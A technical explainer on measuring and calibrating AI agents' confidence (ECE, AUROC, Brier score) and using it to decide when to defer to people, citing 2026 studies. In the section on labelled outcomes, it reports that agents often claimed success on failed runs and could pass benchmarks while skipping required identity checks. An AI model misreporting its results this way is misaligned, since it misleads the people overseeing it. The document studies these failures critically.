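# Calibrating an AI agent's uncertainty estimates, and using uncalibrated risk signals to decide when to defer

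## What it means for an agent's confidence to be calibrated

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search, a code editor or a company database, reads the result, and chooses its next action. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the older way of using language models, which was to ask a question and get an answer. A person can check a single answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake affects its later steps, and the agent may have deleted a file or sent an email before anyone checks its work.

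People who run agents therefore want to know how likely each run is to succeed. The simplest method is to ask the agent. Its answer, a number between 0 and 1, is its confidence. A separate system that watches the agent can also supply this number. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that if the confidence is trustworthy, a user can decide whether to act on the agent's work, verify it, or defer, which means handing the decision to a person or another system. For a coding agent, this might mean accepting high-confidence patches automatically and sending the rest to a human reviewer.

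A language model produces "90%" the same way it produces any other text, so nothing guarantees that 90 out of 100 runs with that estimate will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared estimated and actual success rates on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes across several files. After one agent wrote a patch, a second agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. The figures were 77% against 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the same comparison is worth making for any model.

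Until someone calibrates it, an agent's confidence is only a score that is supposed to rise with the chance of success. Similarly, a risk score is supposed to rise with the chance of failure or harm. A confidence of 0.7 looks more like a probability than a risk grade of "7 out of 10" does, but it doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of success, just as the risk grade doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of disaster.

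### Calibration and how to measure it

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with observed frequency: of the runs given 80%, 80% succeed. Write $c$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, with $Y=1$ for success and $Y=0$ for failure. Calibration then requires

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that the agent states. The condition concerns groups of runs. One failure at 80% refutes nothing, since a fifth of such runs ought to fail.

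Take an invented agent with 200 finished runs, each with an outcome label, the recorded fact of whether it succeeded.

| Stated confidence | Runs | Successes | Observed success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 | 60 | 50% | 40 points |
| 70% | 60 | 24 | 40% | 30 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points |
| All runs (average 80%) | 200 | 90 | 45% | 35 points |

The 45% in the bottom row is the base rate, the share of all runs that succeed. A team that accepted all 120 runs with 90% confidence without checking them would expect 12 failures and get 60.

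A reliability diagram plots these groups with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed success rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. Here the points are (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.3), all below the diagonal, so the agent is overconfident. The diagram doesn't show how many runs each point is based on, so the counts are worth printing beside it.

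The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Real confidences take many values, so the analyst first sorts the runs into $B$ bins of similar confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ runs, with average confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$, then

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert .$$

With one bin for each stated value, the ECE in the example is $0.6\times0.4+0.3\times0.3+0.1\times0.2=0.35$. This equals the gap between average confidence and base rate because the agent is overconfident in every bin. If an agent were overconfident on some runs and underconfident on others, its average confidence could match the base rate even though its ECE was large.

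Lin and colleagues point out that the value of ECE depends on the number of bins and on whether the bins have equal widths or equal numbers of cases, and that these choices can change which of two methods scores better. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret or compare with others if its binning isn't reported.

### Discrimination, a separate property

The example agent's numbers are far too high, yet their order is right: runs given 90% succeeded more often than runs given 70%, and those more often than runs given 50%. Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures, whatever its numerical level. The standard measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pick one successful run $i$ and one failed run $j$ at random; AUROC is the chance that the success has the higher confidence,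 with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_i>c_j)+\tfrac12\Pr(c_i=c_j).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is chance level. The 90 successes and 110 failures in the example form 9,900 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 3,336 of them, the two tie in 4,548, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2,016. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $(3{,}336+2{,}274)/9{,}900=0.567$, not much better than chance. The treatment of ties matters when an agent states only a few round values. Written definitions, including Rabanser and colleagues' formula, often count only the pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. On these 200 runs, that would give 0.337 and make a weakly useful score look worse than chance.

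AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing change to them leaves it unchanged. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) stress in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that AUROC therefore cannot distinguish a well-scaled probability from an inflated one. Halving every confidence in the example, to 45%, 35% and 25%, reduces ECE from 0.35 to 0.05 while AUROC stays at 0.567.

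An agent can also be calibrated without discriminating at all between successes and failures. If it states 45% confidence for every run and 45% of the runs succeed, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But every pair of a success and a failure is tied, so AUROC is exactly 0.5 and the confidence can't be used to tell which runs will fail. Conversely, an agent that states 99% for each of the 90 successes and 98% for each of the 110 failures ranks the runs perfectly but has an ECE of 0.54.

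Poor discrimination limits how much deferring can reduce errors, and rescaling the confidence scores does not remove that limit. Suppose the example agent keeps the 120 runs it rated at 90% and defers the other 80. Its coverage, the share of cases it handles alone, is 60%. Its selective risk, the error rate among those cases, is 50%. If it deferred nothing, its error rate would be 55%, so handing 80 runs to people lowers the error rate on the runs it handles by five percentage points.

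### The Brier score

The Brier score responds to both properties at once. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2 .$$

A failed run given 90% confidence receives a penalty of 0.81, and a successful one receives 0.01. The average penalty over the 200 runs is 0.370.

The squared penalty has a useful consequence. If a run's real chance of success is $q$ and the agent states $p$, the expected penalty is

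$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p=q$. An agent cannot improve its expected score by shading its estimate up or down. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this feature proper. ECE lacks it, as the agent that states 45% for everything demonstrates: that agent has a perfect ECE even if it could have told some of the failures apart.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, the result is

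$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-P_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where $P_k$ is the $k$-th stated value, $\bar y_k$ the success rate of the $n_k$ runs that received it, and $\bar y$ the base rate. Reliability, despite its name, is a penalty for miscalibration. Resolution is a credit for groups whose success rates differ from the base rate, and it is closely related to discrimination. Uncertainty depends on the base rate alone.

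For the example the three terms are $0.127-0.0045+0.2475=0.370$. The miscalibration is large, and the agent's confidence carries little information about which tasks will succeed. An agent that stated the true success rate of each group (50%, 40% and 30%) would score 0.243, while one that stated 45% every time would score 0.248. A Brier score should therefore be compared with the score from always stating the base rate. At the 22% success rate that Kaddour and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Pro, an agent that always stated 22% would score 0.172 without any ability to tell which tasks will succeed.

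| What the agent states on the same 200 runs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% or 50%, as in the example | 0.35 | 0.370 | 0.567 |
| Half of each of those figures | 0.05 | 0.246 | 0.567 |
| 45% every time | 0 | 0.248 | 0.5 |
| 99% for successes, 98% for failures | 0.54 | 0.528 | 1 |

Measurements of real systems also show that calibration can improve while discrimination stays the same. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), an audit of systems in which several agents deliberate over candidate answers, found an ECE of 0.278 and an AUROC of 0.721. A recalibration map, a function that turns raw scores into probabilities, reduced ECE to 0.008 on candidates not used to fit it but left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.720. Weather forecasters have long known that statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert state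 in their notes on forecast verification.

### Where these ideas come from

Most of this vocabulary is older than machine learning. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score for rain forecasts intended to prevent forecasters from gaining by "hedging" or "playing the system". His version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the penalties for "rain" and "no rain". Brier also compared forecasters with one who states the base rate every day, and warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gave calibration its familiar definition, that 30% of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30% probability should occur in the long run. Dawid noted that experienced weather forecasters were on the whole well calibrated.

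Older neural networks were also fairly well calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small image classifier of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on the same images. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper made ECE and the reliability diagram common tools in machine learning, and research on agents has since adopted both.

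### Confidence in what, and on which runs

A weather forecast states which event it predicts, but an agent's confidence may refer to the next tool call, the current patch or the whole task, and an agent can be calibrated on one of these and not on another. Lin and colleagues prove this with a two-step task in which both steps succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Confidence of 50% in each step is calibrated, but multiplying the two gives 25% for the task, which succeeds half the time. If instead one step needs heads and the other tails, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. Steps in a real run also depend on one another, so calibrated confidence in each step does not guarantee a calibrated forecast for the run.

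For that reason Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, define calibration over the complete run, so that among runs with confidence $c$, a share $c$ should succeed. Raghu and colleagues extend this to every point in the run, where confidence should match the agent's success rate if it were restarted many times from that point. This rate can fall after a bad action and recover after a good one, so calibrated confidence should change with it. From here on, confidence means confidence that the whole run succeeds, unless the text names another event.

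An agent's calibration depends as much on the set of runs as on the event being predicted. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 on the lowest difficulty tier and between 0.31 and 0.41 on the upper tiers. A claim that an agent is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

### With labelled outcomes and without

A team with labelled outcomes can compute everything above. It can find that about half of the runs rated 90% succeed, correct the scale, and estimate the error rate that would remain under a given rule for deferring. These estimates apply to runs like the ones it labelled, and they carry sampling error. In the example, 60 of the 120 runs rated 90% succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 59% for the true success rate and rules out 90%. Of the 20 runs rated 50%, 6 succeeded, which gives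 an interval of 15% to 52%, so the 50% rating could be right. Estimates of how well confidence ranks runs can be just as uncertain. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing finished patches, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance.

Many teams have no labels, because each label requires a full run and a judgement of whether it succeeded. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, counts this lack of labels among the ordinary constraints of deployment. Without labels, a team can report that the agent stated 90% confidence, but has no basis for reporting a 90% chance of success. Checking whether the scores rank risky runs first also requires labels, since AUROC needs them as much as ECE does. A ranking that worked on someone else's tasks is encouraging, but doesn't show that the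 scores will rank this team's runs correctly. The team can still sort its runs by score and send the least confident tenth to a reviewer, which fixes the reviewer's workload but leaves unknown how many of the failures the reviewer will see.

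## Getting an uncertainty estimate from an agent

A team can get an uncertainty score for a run by asking the agent for a percentage, repeating the task to see whether the results agree, or having a second model review the work. It can also read the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its output, or train a separate predictor on past runs. The table below draws on the access and resources that Lin and colleagues list for these signals, and adds a row for the reviewer.

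| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per run | Labelled runs needed first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Text output | A few words of output | No |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text output | One more run per sample | No |
| Review by a second model | The finished work and its surroundings | One review, itself a short agent run | No |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token | Almost none | No |
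| Features of the whole run | The run's log, often with token probabilities | Almost none once trained | Yes |
| Hidden-state probe | The model's internal activations | Almost none once trained | Yes |

A team that uses a closed model through its provider's interface often gets only text. It can still ask the model how confident it is, run the task several times and compare the results, or review the output. But it can't train a probe, because that requires access to the model's internal activations.

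### Signals that need only text

A one-line prompt can ask the agent to state its confidence as a percentage, either once at the end or with every tool call. Lin and colleagues collect evidence that these numbers tend to be high and round, and warn against treating them as readings of the model's internal state. A model can give a plausible explanation for its answer that leaves out what influenced the answer, and a stated percentage comes from a similar process. Training can make the number more informative, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found for small agents.

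To measure agreement, the team runs the same task several times and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer. If six of eight runs name the same person, the score is 0.75. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to use five to ten samples for models that don't expose token probabilities, which raises the cost about five to ten times. Results are harder to compare when the answer is a series of actions instead of a name. Lin and colleagues note that two different database queries can return the same result, while identical calls can return different results after the environment changes. An agent that sends emails or edits a live database also needs a sandbox for the repeated runs.

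*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) compared the two signals on agents that answer hard research questions by searching the web. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are difficult to find online, the agent's stated confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.92 for GLM-4.7 and 0.90 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The best of ten agreement measures, each using eight runs per question, reached 0.84 and 0.86. Agreement did better only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, with 0.82 against 0.74 for GLM-4.7 and 0.78 against 0.76 for Qwen. The results on these tasks therefore didn't justify using eight times the computation.

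### Signals from inside the model

Where token probabilities are available, using them takes almost no extra compute. They are commonly summarized as perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it produced. But perplexity measures uncertainty about what to write next, so an agent with three equally good next actions will look uncertain even if all three lead to success. In Li and colleagues' tests of five open models, last-step perplexity had AUROCs from 0.48 (DeepSeek-V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam) to 0.85 (Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on BrowseComp). Stated confidence at the last step had a higher AUROC than perplexity for every model on every benchmark, with an average of 0.85.

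A predictor trained on labelled runs can use more of the record. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared three such predictors on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, each doing Bash, SQL and Python tasks:

- Recalibrated token probabilities gave AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70 across the nine combinations of model and task type.
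- Features of the whole run, following the method of Zhang and colleagues, gave 0.58 to 0.80 and beat token probabilities in all nine. These features describe how the model's confidence changes from step to step.
- A probe on the model's hidden states gave 0.65 to 0.84. It averages the internal activations at the points where the agent commits to an action, compresses the average to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression that predicts success.

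For DeepSeek-Coder on Python, the recalibrated token probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated (ECE 0.002) but barely better than chance at predicting which runs would fail (AUROC 0.52). The probe had an AUROC of 0.78 on the same runs.

These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Mammen and colleagues didn't include a stated percentage in the comparison, so their results don't show that a probe works better than asking the model for its confidence. Adding more signals doesn't always help, either. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on five uncertainty signals together, and none outperformed stated confidence alone at any point in the run.

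### Before, during or after the run

An estimate made before the run can send a hard task to a person before the agent spends anything on it. An estimate during the run could stop a failing attempt early, and one made afterwards can decide whether to accept the result. Kaddour and colleagues compared all three moments on their 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, where the average fix changed 107 lines, each time asking a second agent built on the same model. This agent could read and search the repository but couldn't edit files or run tests. There were four settings:

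- Before the run, the estimating agent saw the task description and the repository.
- During the run, it saw the partial record at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the run, it saw the repository with the finished patch applied and judged whether the patch was correct.
- In a second version of the after-run review, the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The next table leaves out the estimates made during the run. The brackets hold 95% intervals where the paper gives them.

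| Model and true success rate | Setting | Average estimate | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 [0.50, 0.75] | 0.35 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 [0.46, 0.70] | 0.42 |
| | After, seeking bugs | 61% | 0.55 [0.42, 0.68] | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| | After, seeking bugs | 62% | 0.57 [0.43, 0.70] | 0.53 |
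| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 [0.49, 0.78] | 0.38 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 [0.42, 0.67] | 0.37 |
| | After, seeking bugs | 47% | 0.64 [0.51, 0.76] | 0.24 |

Every average estimate is well above the true success rate. Overconfidence was also much more common than underconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates before the run averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks.

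The evidence on ranking is much weaker. Only one of the intervals, for Claude Opus 4.5 seeking bugs, is entirely above 0.5. All three models ranked tasks better before the run than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though the later reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the run because the fix depended on a browser setting whose exact name it couldn't look up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, and the patch failed. The explanation is reasonable, but the differences are small enough to be noise. If the timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would still all come out the same way one time in four.

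### Why falling confidence may mean little

Confidence usually fell as the coding runs went on. Between the 25% and 75% checkpoints, the average estimate went from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. These falls were a poor warning of failure because they happened on successful and failed runs alike, and the average confidence for eventual successes stayed within five points of the average for eventual failures. Claude's falls did correlate weakly with the outcome, but they were larger on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped below 40% would have stopped most of Claude's runs by the third checkpoint, including many that were going to succeed.

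At that checkpoint the AUROC was 0.53 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2-Codex looks better on ECE, which improved from 0.32 to 0.19 during the run because its average estimate fell towards the 35% success rate, even though its AUROC stayed near chance.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in web research. Halfway through a run, none of their signals had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. The AUROC of stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the final step. They attribute this pattern to how often these agents abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. Low confidence partway through a run may therefore describe an approach that the agent soon drops.

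Command-line work gave better early signals. On TerminalBench 2.0, the halfway AUROC was 0.72 for GLM-4.7, 0.78 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B. Agents switched approach less often there, perhaps because their earlier commands had already changed files and limited their next steps. A team that wants to act on confidence during a run should therefore test it on its own type of task. A simple baseline is a predictor that uses only the step number. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on four models, with runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat this baseline.

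Both sets of results are also hard to apply during a live run. Kaddour and colleagues and Li and colleagues placed their checkpoints at percentages of the finished run, but nobody knows while an agent is still running whether step 20 is the halfway point.

For web research, agents also did better when they waited until the end to act on their confidence. Li and colleagues compared agents that paused to rethink whenever their confidence dipped with agents that finished and then started again if their final confidence was low. For a similar number of steps, the agents that started again were more accurate on all three research benchmarks.

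### Why after-run estimates differ so much

Li and colleagues' average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run is much higher than Kaddour and colleagues' 0.51 to 0.58. The difference can't be due to coding tasks alone, because final confidence on TerminalBench 2.0 reached an AUROC of 0.79 for GLM-4.7, 0.87 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 0.85 for Qwen3.5-27B. A likelier reason is the evidence available to the estimator. Li and colleagues' agents rated their own work with the results of their commands still in view, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had a finished patch that they couldn't run. The experiments also used different models and tasks, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but a team that gets poor estimates from a read-only reviewer has good reason to try one that can run tests.

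Using a reviewer from another company did not solve the problem in a small test on 25 tasks, where GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro were overconfident about both their own patches and each other's. GPT-5.2-Codex's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT-5.2-Codex's. The AUROCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.57.

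### Whether asking for bugs adds information

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate for all three models. Sometimes it clearly produced a better review. For example, a failed patch for the Open Library website added a missing identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-seeking reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

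Lowering every estimate equally can reduce ECE without changing the ranking, so a lower average doesn't prove that the reviewing improved. Kaddour and colleagues measured the drop separately for patches that worked and patches that didn't. For GPT-5.2-Codex it was 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, so the prompt had mostly lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. For Gemini 3 Pro the drops were 5 and 18 points, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 8 and 16. The larger drops on failing patches suggest that these two reviewers found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

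For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling reduced calibration error more than the bug-seeking prompt did. It fits a curve from raw scores to labelled outcomes, and it lowered the ordinary reviewer's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-seeking prompt. The reviewer's ranking stayed as weak as before.

The bug-seeking review cost $0.52 per task, and the ordinary one cost $0.23. For a model that behaves like GPT-5.2-Codex, a team with labels can use the ordinary review and save the difference. A team without labels may still benefit from the bug-seeking review's lower estimates if its agent fails often, but those estimates could be too low on tasks where the agent usually succeeds.

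### How tools change stated confidence

The tools an agent uses also affect the confidence it states. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs the agent's code and returns the output or an error. They tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three forms: answering directly, prompted to use a tool, and trained by reinforcement learning to use one. They then averaged the stated confidence on the questions that all three forms got wrong.

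| Tool and question set | No tool | Tool by prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and the code interpreter lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message. A search nearly always returns results, and pages that share words with the question can seem to support a wrong answer.

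The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical. The measure covers only wrong answers, so it would also improve if the model became less confident about everything. The improvement from code is modest, since the trained model still reported 87% to 89% average confidence in its wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues say they don't know how the effect changes with scale, because they tested no model above 7 billion parameters. For a search agent, the result is a good reason to compare confidence with and without the tool, but it doesn't supply a correction that would carry over to a larger model.

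### Tests on newer models

Tests from the second half of 2026 still find overconfidence, though its size varies widely between models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave agents 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each, with the relevant documents hidden in a larger folder. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence on those 118 averaged 98%, and 81% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 gave a usable confidence number for 118 answers and stated at least 90% for 81 of them. Its confidence on those 81 averaged 94%, and 89% of them were right. Fable 5 also used the lower part of the scale more. The published counts give an AUROC of about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol if answers within each of the paper's four confidence bands are treated as ties. These are rough figures from few questions,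 and an audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, which exaggerates the overconfidence.

Estimates made before the run are also too high. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average prediction exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, all three models lowered their predictions, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

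Agents can also underrate their own work. *AgentTime*, a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), had agents rebuild programs from scratch and then score their work from 0 to 100 without access to the hidden tests that set the official score. The agents were predicting a test score rather than a probability of success, but their predictions can still show overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s on several runs whose official scores were below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

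Opus 5 was also very good at the task, with an average official score of about 97%, so simply tending to give estimates in the 80s would make it look underconfident. On its worst failure, rebuilding PHP, its estimate was about as far off as Opus 4.8's. Both models estimated around 70, and the official scores were 7 and 14.5. Still, a team that had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's estimates would have made Opus 5's less accurate by applying the same correction.

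## Collecting labelled outcomes to calibrate against

To measure how far its agent's estimates are off, a team needs runs with known outcomes. It has to define success before labelling any of them, because calibration turns the agent's confidence into the probability of success as the team defined it.

### What the number should predict

Labels based only on the final result can miss rule-breaking. τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, scores a run by the final state of the database, so an agent can pass by refunding the right customer even if it skips a required identity check. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites two studies in which checks of this kind gave credit to runs that broke the required procedure or returned nothing. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out the same limit in OSWorld, a set of desktop-computer tasks whose scoring ignores how the agent reached the final state. If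 a team calibrates against such labels, 90% will mean a 90% chance of the right final state, whether or not the agent followed the rules. A team that also cares about the rules can label results and rule-breaking separately, and calibrate a number for each. The rule-breaking label needs a written definition, since reviewers may disagree over which actions are risky.

The agent's closing message can't serve as the label. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured how often agents claimed success on runs that had failed. On τ²-bench, they did so in 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the customer can also operate tools, and in 45–48% of failures in the domains where only the agent can. Among failed coding-agent runs on AppWorld that ended with an explicit status claim, 76% claimed success.

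Some outcomes also arrive late. A bug fix can pass its tests today and cause an outage in three weeks. The team therefore needs a fixed waiting period, such as 30 days, and should use only runs at least that old. If it keeps recent runs that have already failed but drops those still pending, the agent will look worse than it is, and if it counts the pending runs as successes, the agent will look better than it is.

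### Steps or whole runs

A 50-step run yields 50 step labels but only one run label, so it is tempting to calibrate the steps and multiply. The coin example from Lin and colleagues showed that this can fail, because multiplying ignores any link between the steps. If two steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

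In the coin example, the formula gives $1/4+\rho/4$, which is 1/2 when both steps need heads ($\rho=1$) and 0 when they need opposite sides ($\rho=-1$). For two steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it gives $0.81+0.09\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the run's success rate from 81% to 85.5%.

Multiplying per-step accuracies underestimates the chance that an agent makes no wrong step, and does so by a larger factor in longer runs. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which a built-in planner can label each step. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the measured accuracies of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no wrong step, but 62% of runs had none. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The estimates were too low because an agent that has made no mistake so far is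 less likely than average to make one next.

If the product is calculated from the agent's stated confidences instead of measured accuracies, errors in those confidences can also make it too high or too low. On the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in its steps was too low at all 50 steps. In another of Lin and colleagues' tests, a different model was overconfident on chains of four maths questions. The product of its confidences averaged 84%, but it got only 42% of the chains entirely right. Overconfidence on individual questions had raised the product by 47 points, and the link between questions offset only a little of that error by raising the true rate by about 5 points.

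Step labels also depend heavily on what counts as a good step. On the same Qwen3.5-9B runs, the correlation between a step's success and a clean record up to that point was 0.04 under the lenient label described above and 0.40 under a label that required progress towards the goal. A third label counts a step as good if the run can still succeed afterwards. This removes the multiplication problem, but the label can't be observed directly, and estimating it requires restarting the run many times from that point.

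Most teams will find it simpler to label the final outcome of each run than to label every step. They can then attach that outcome to every confidence the agent stated during the run. The final outcome is also the event they want to predict.

### Measuring calibration at each checkpoint

Lin and colleagues call each point at which the agent states its confidence a checkpoint. They require calibration at every checkpoint separately, so among runs where the agent states confidence $p$ at step $t$, a share $p$ should eventually succeed. Their summary measure, trajectory-checkpoint ECE, pairs each stated confidence with the run's final outcome and computes an ordinary ECE over all the pairs. Because this measure pools early and late steps, they also break the result down by step.

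The breakdown matters a lot in their test of Qwen2.5-32B on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. The gaps below are confidence minus success rate, in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

| Step | Runs reaching it | Average confidence | Success rate | Gap | Gap after a pooled correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 | −7 |
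| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 | +26 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 | +32 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 | +41 |

The agent was underconfident at the start and badly overconfident in its longest runs. A single correction fitted to all steps reduced the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence in place. Few runs reach those late steps, so a report should give the number of runs and the signed gap for each step. ECE is a poor guide there because it tends to be too high in small groups.

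Lin and colleagues fitted their step-number baseline to some labelled runs and tested it on others. How well stated confidence performed against that baseline depended on the task and the model.

| Task and model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
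| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered the same HotpotQA questions. Its runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). Stated confidence ranked them better, but its ECE was 0.248, more than 0.2 worse than the baseline's.

The baseline has an advantage in the ECE comparison because it learned from labels. Correcting the stated confidences with labels brought their ECE on ALFWorld close to the baseline's, but their AUROCs stayed near chance, at 0.549 and 0.498. Step number ranks runs well on ALFWorld because successful runs finish early, while failing ones use up the 50-step limit. The difference in AUROC on HotpotQA is too small to be conclusive.

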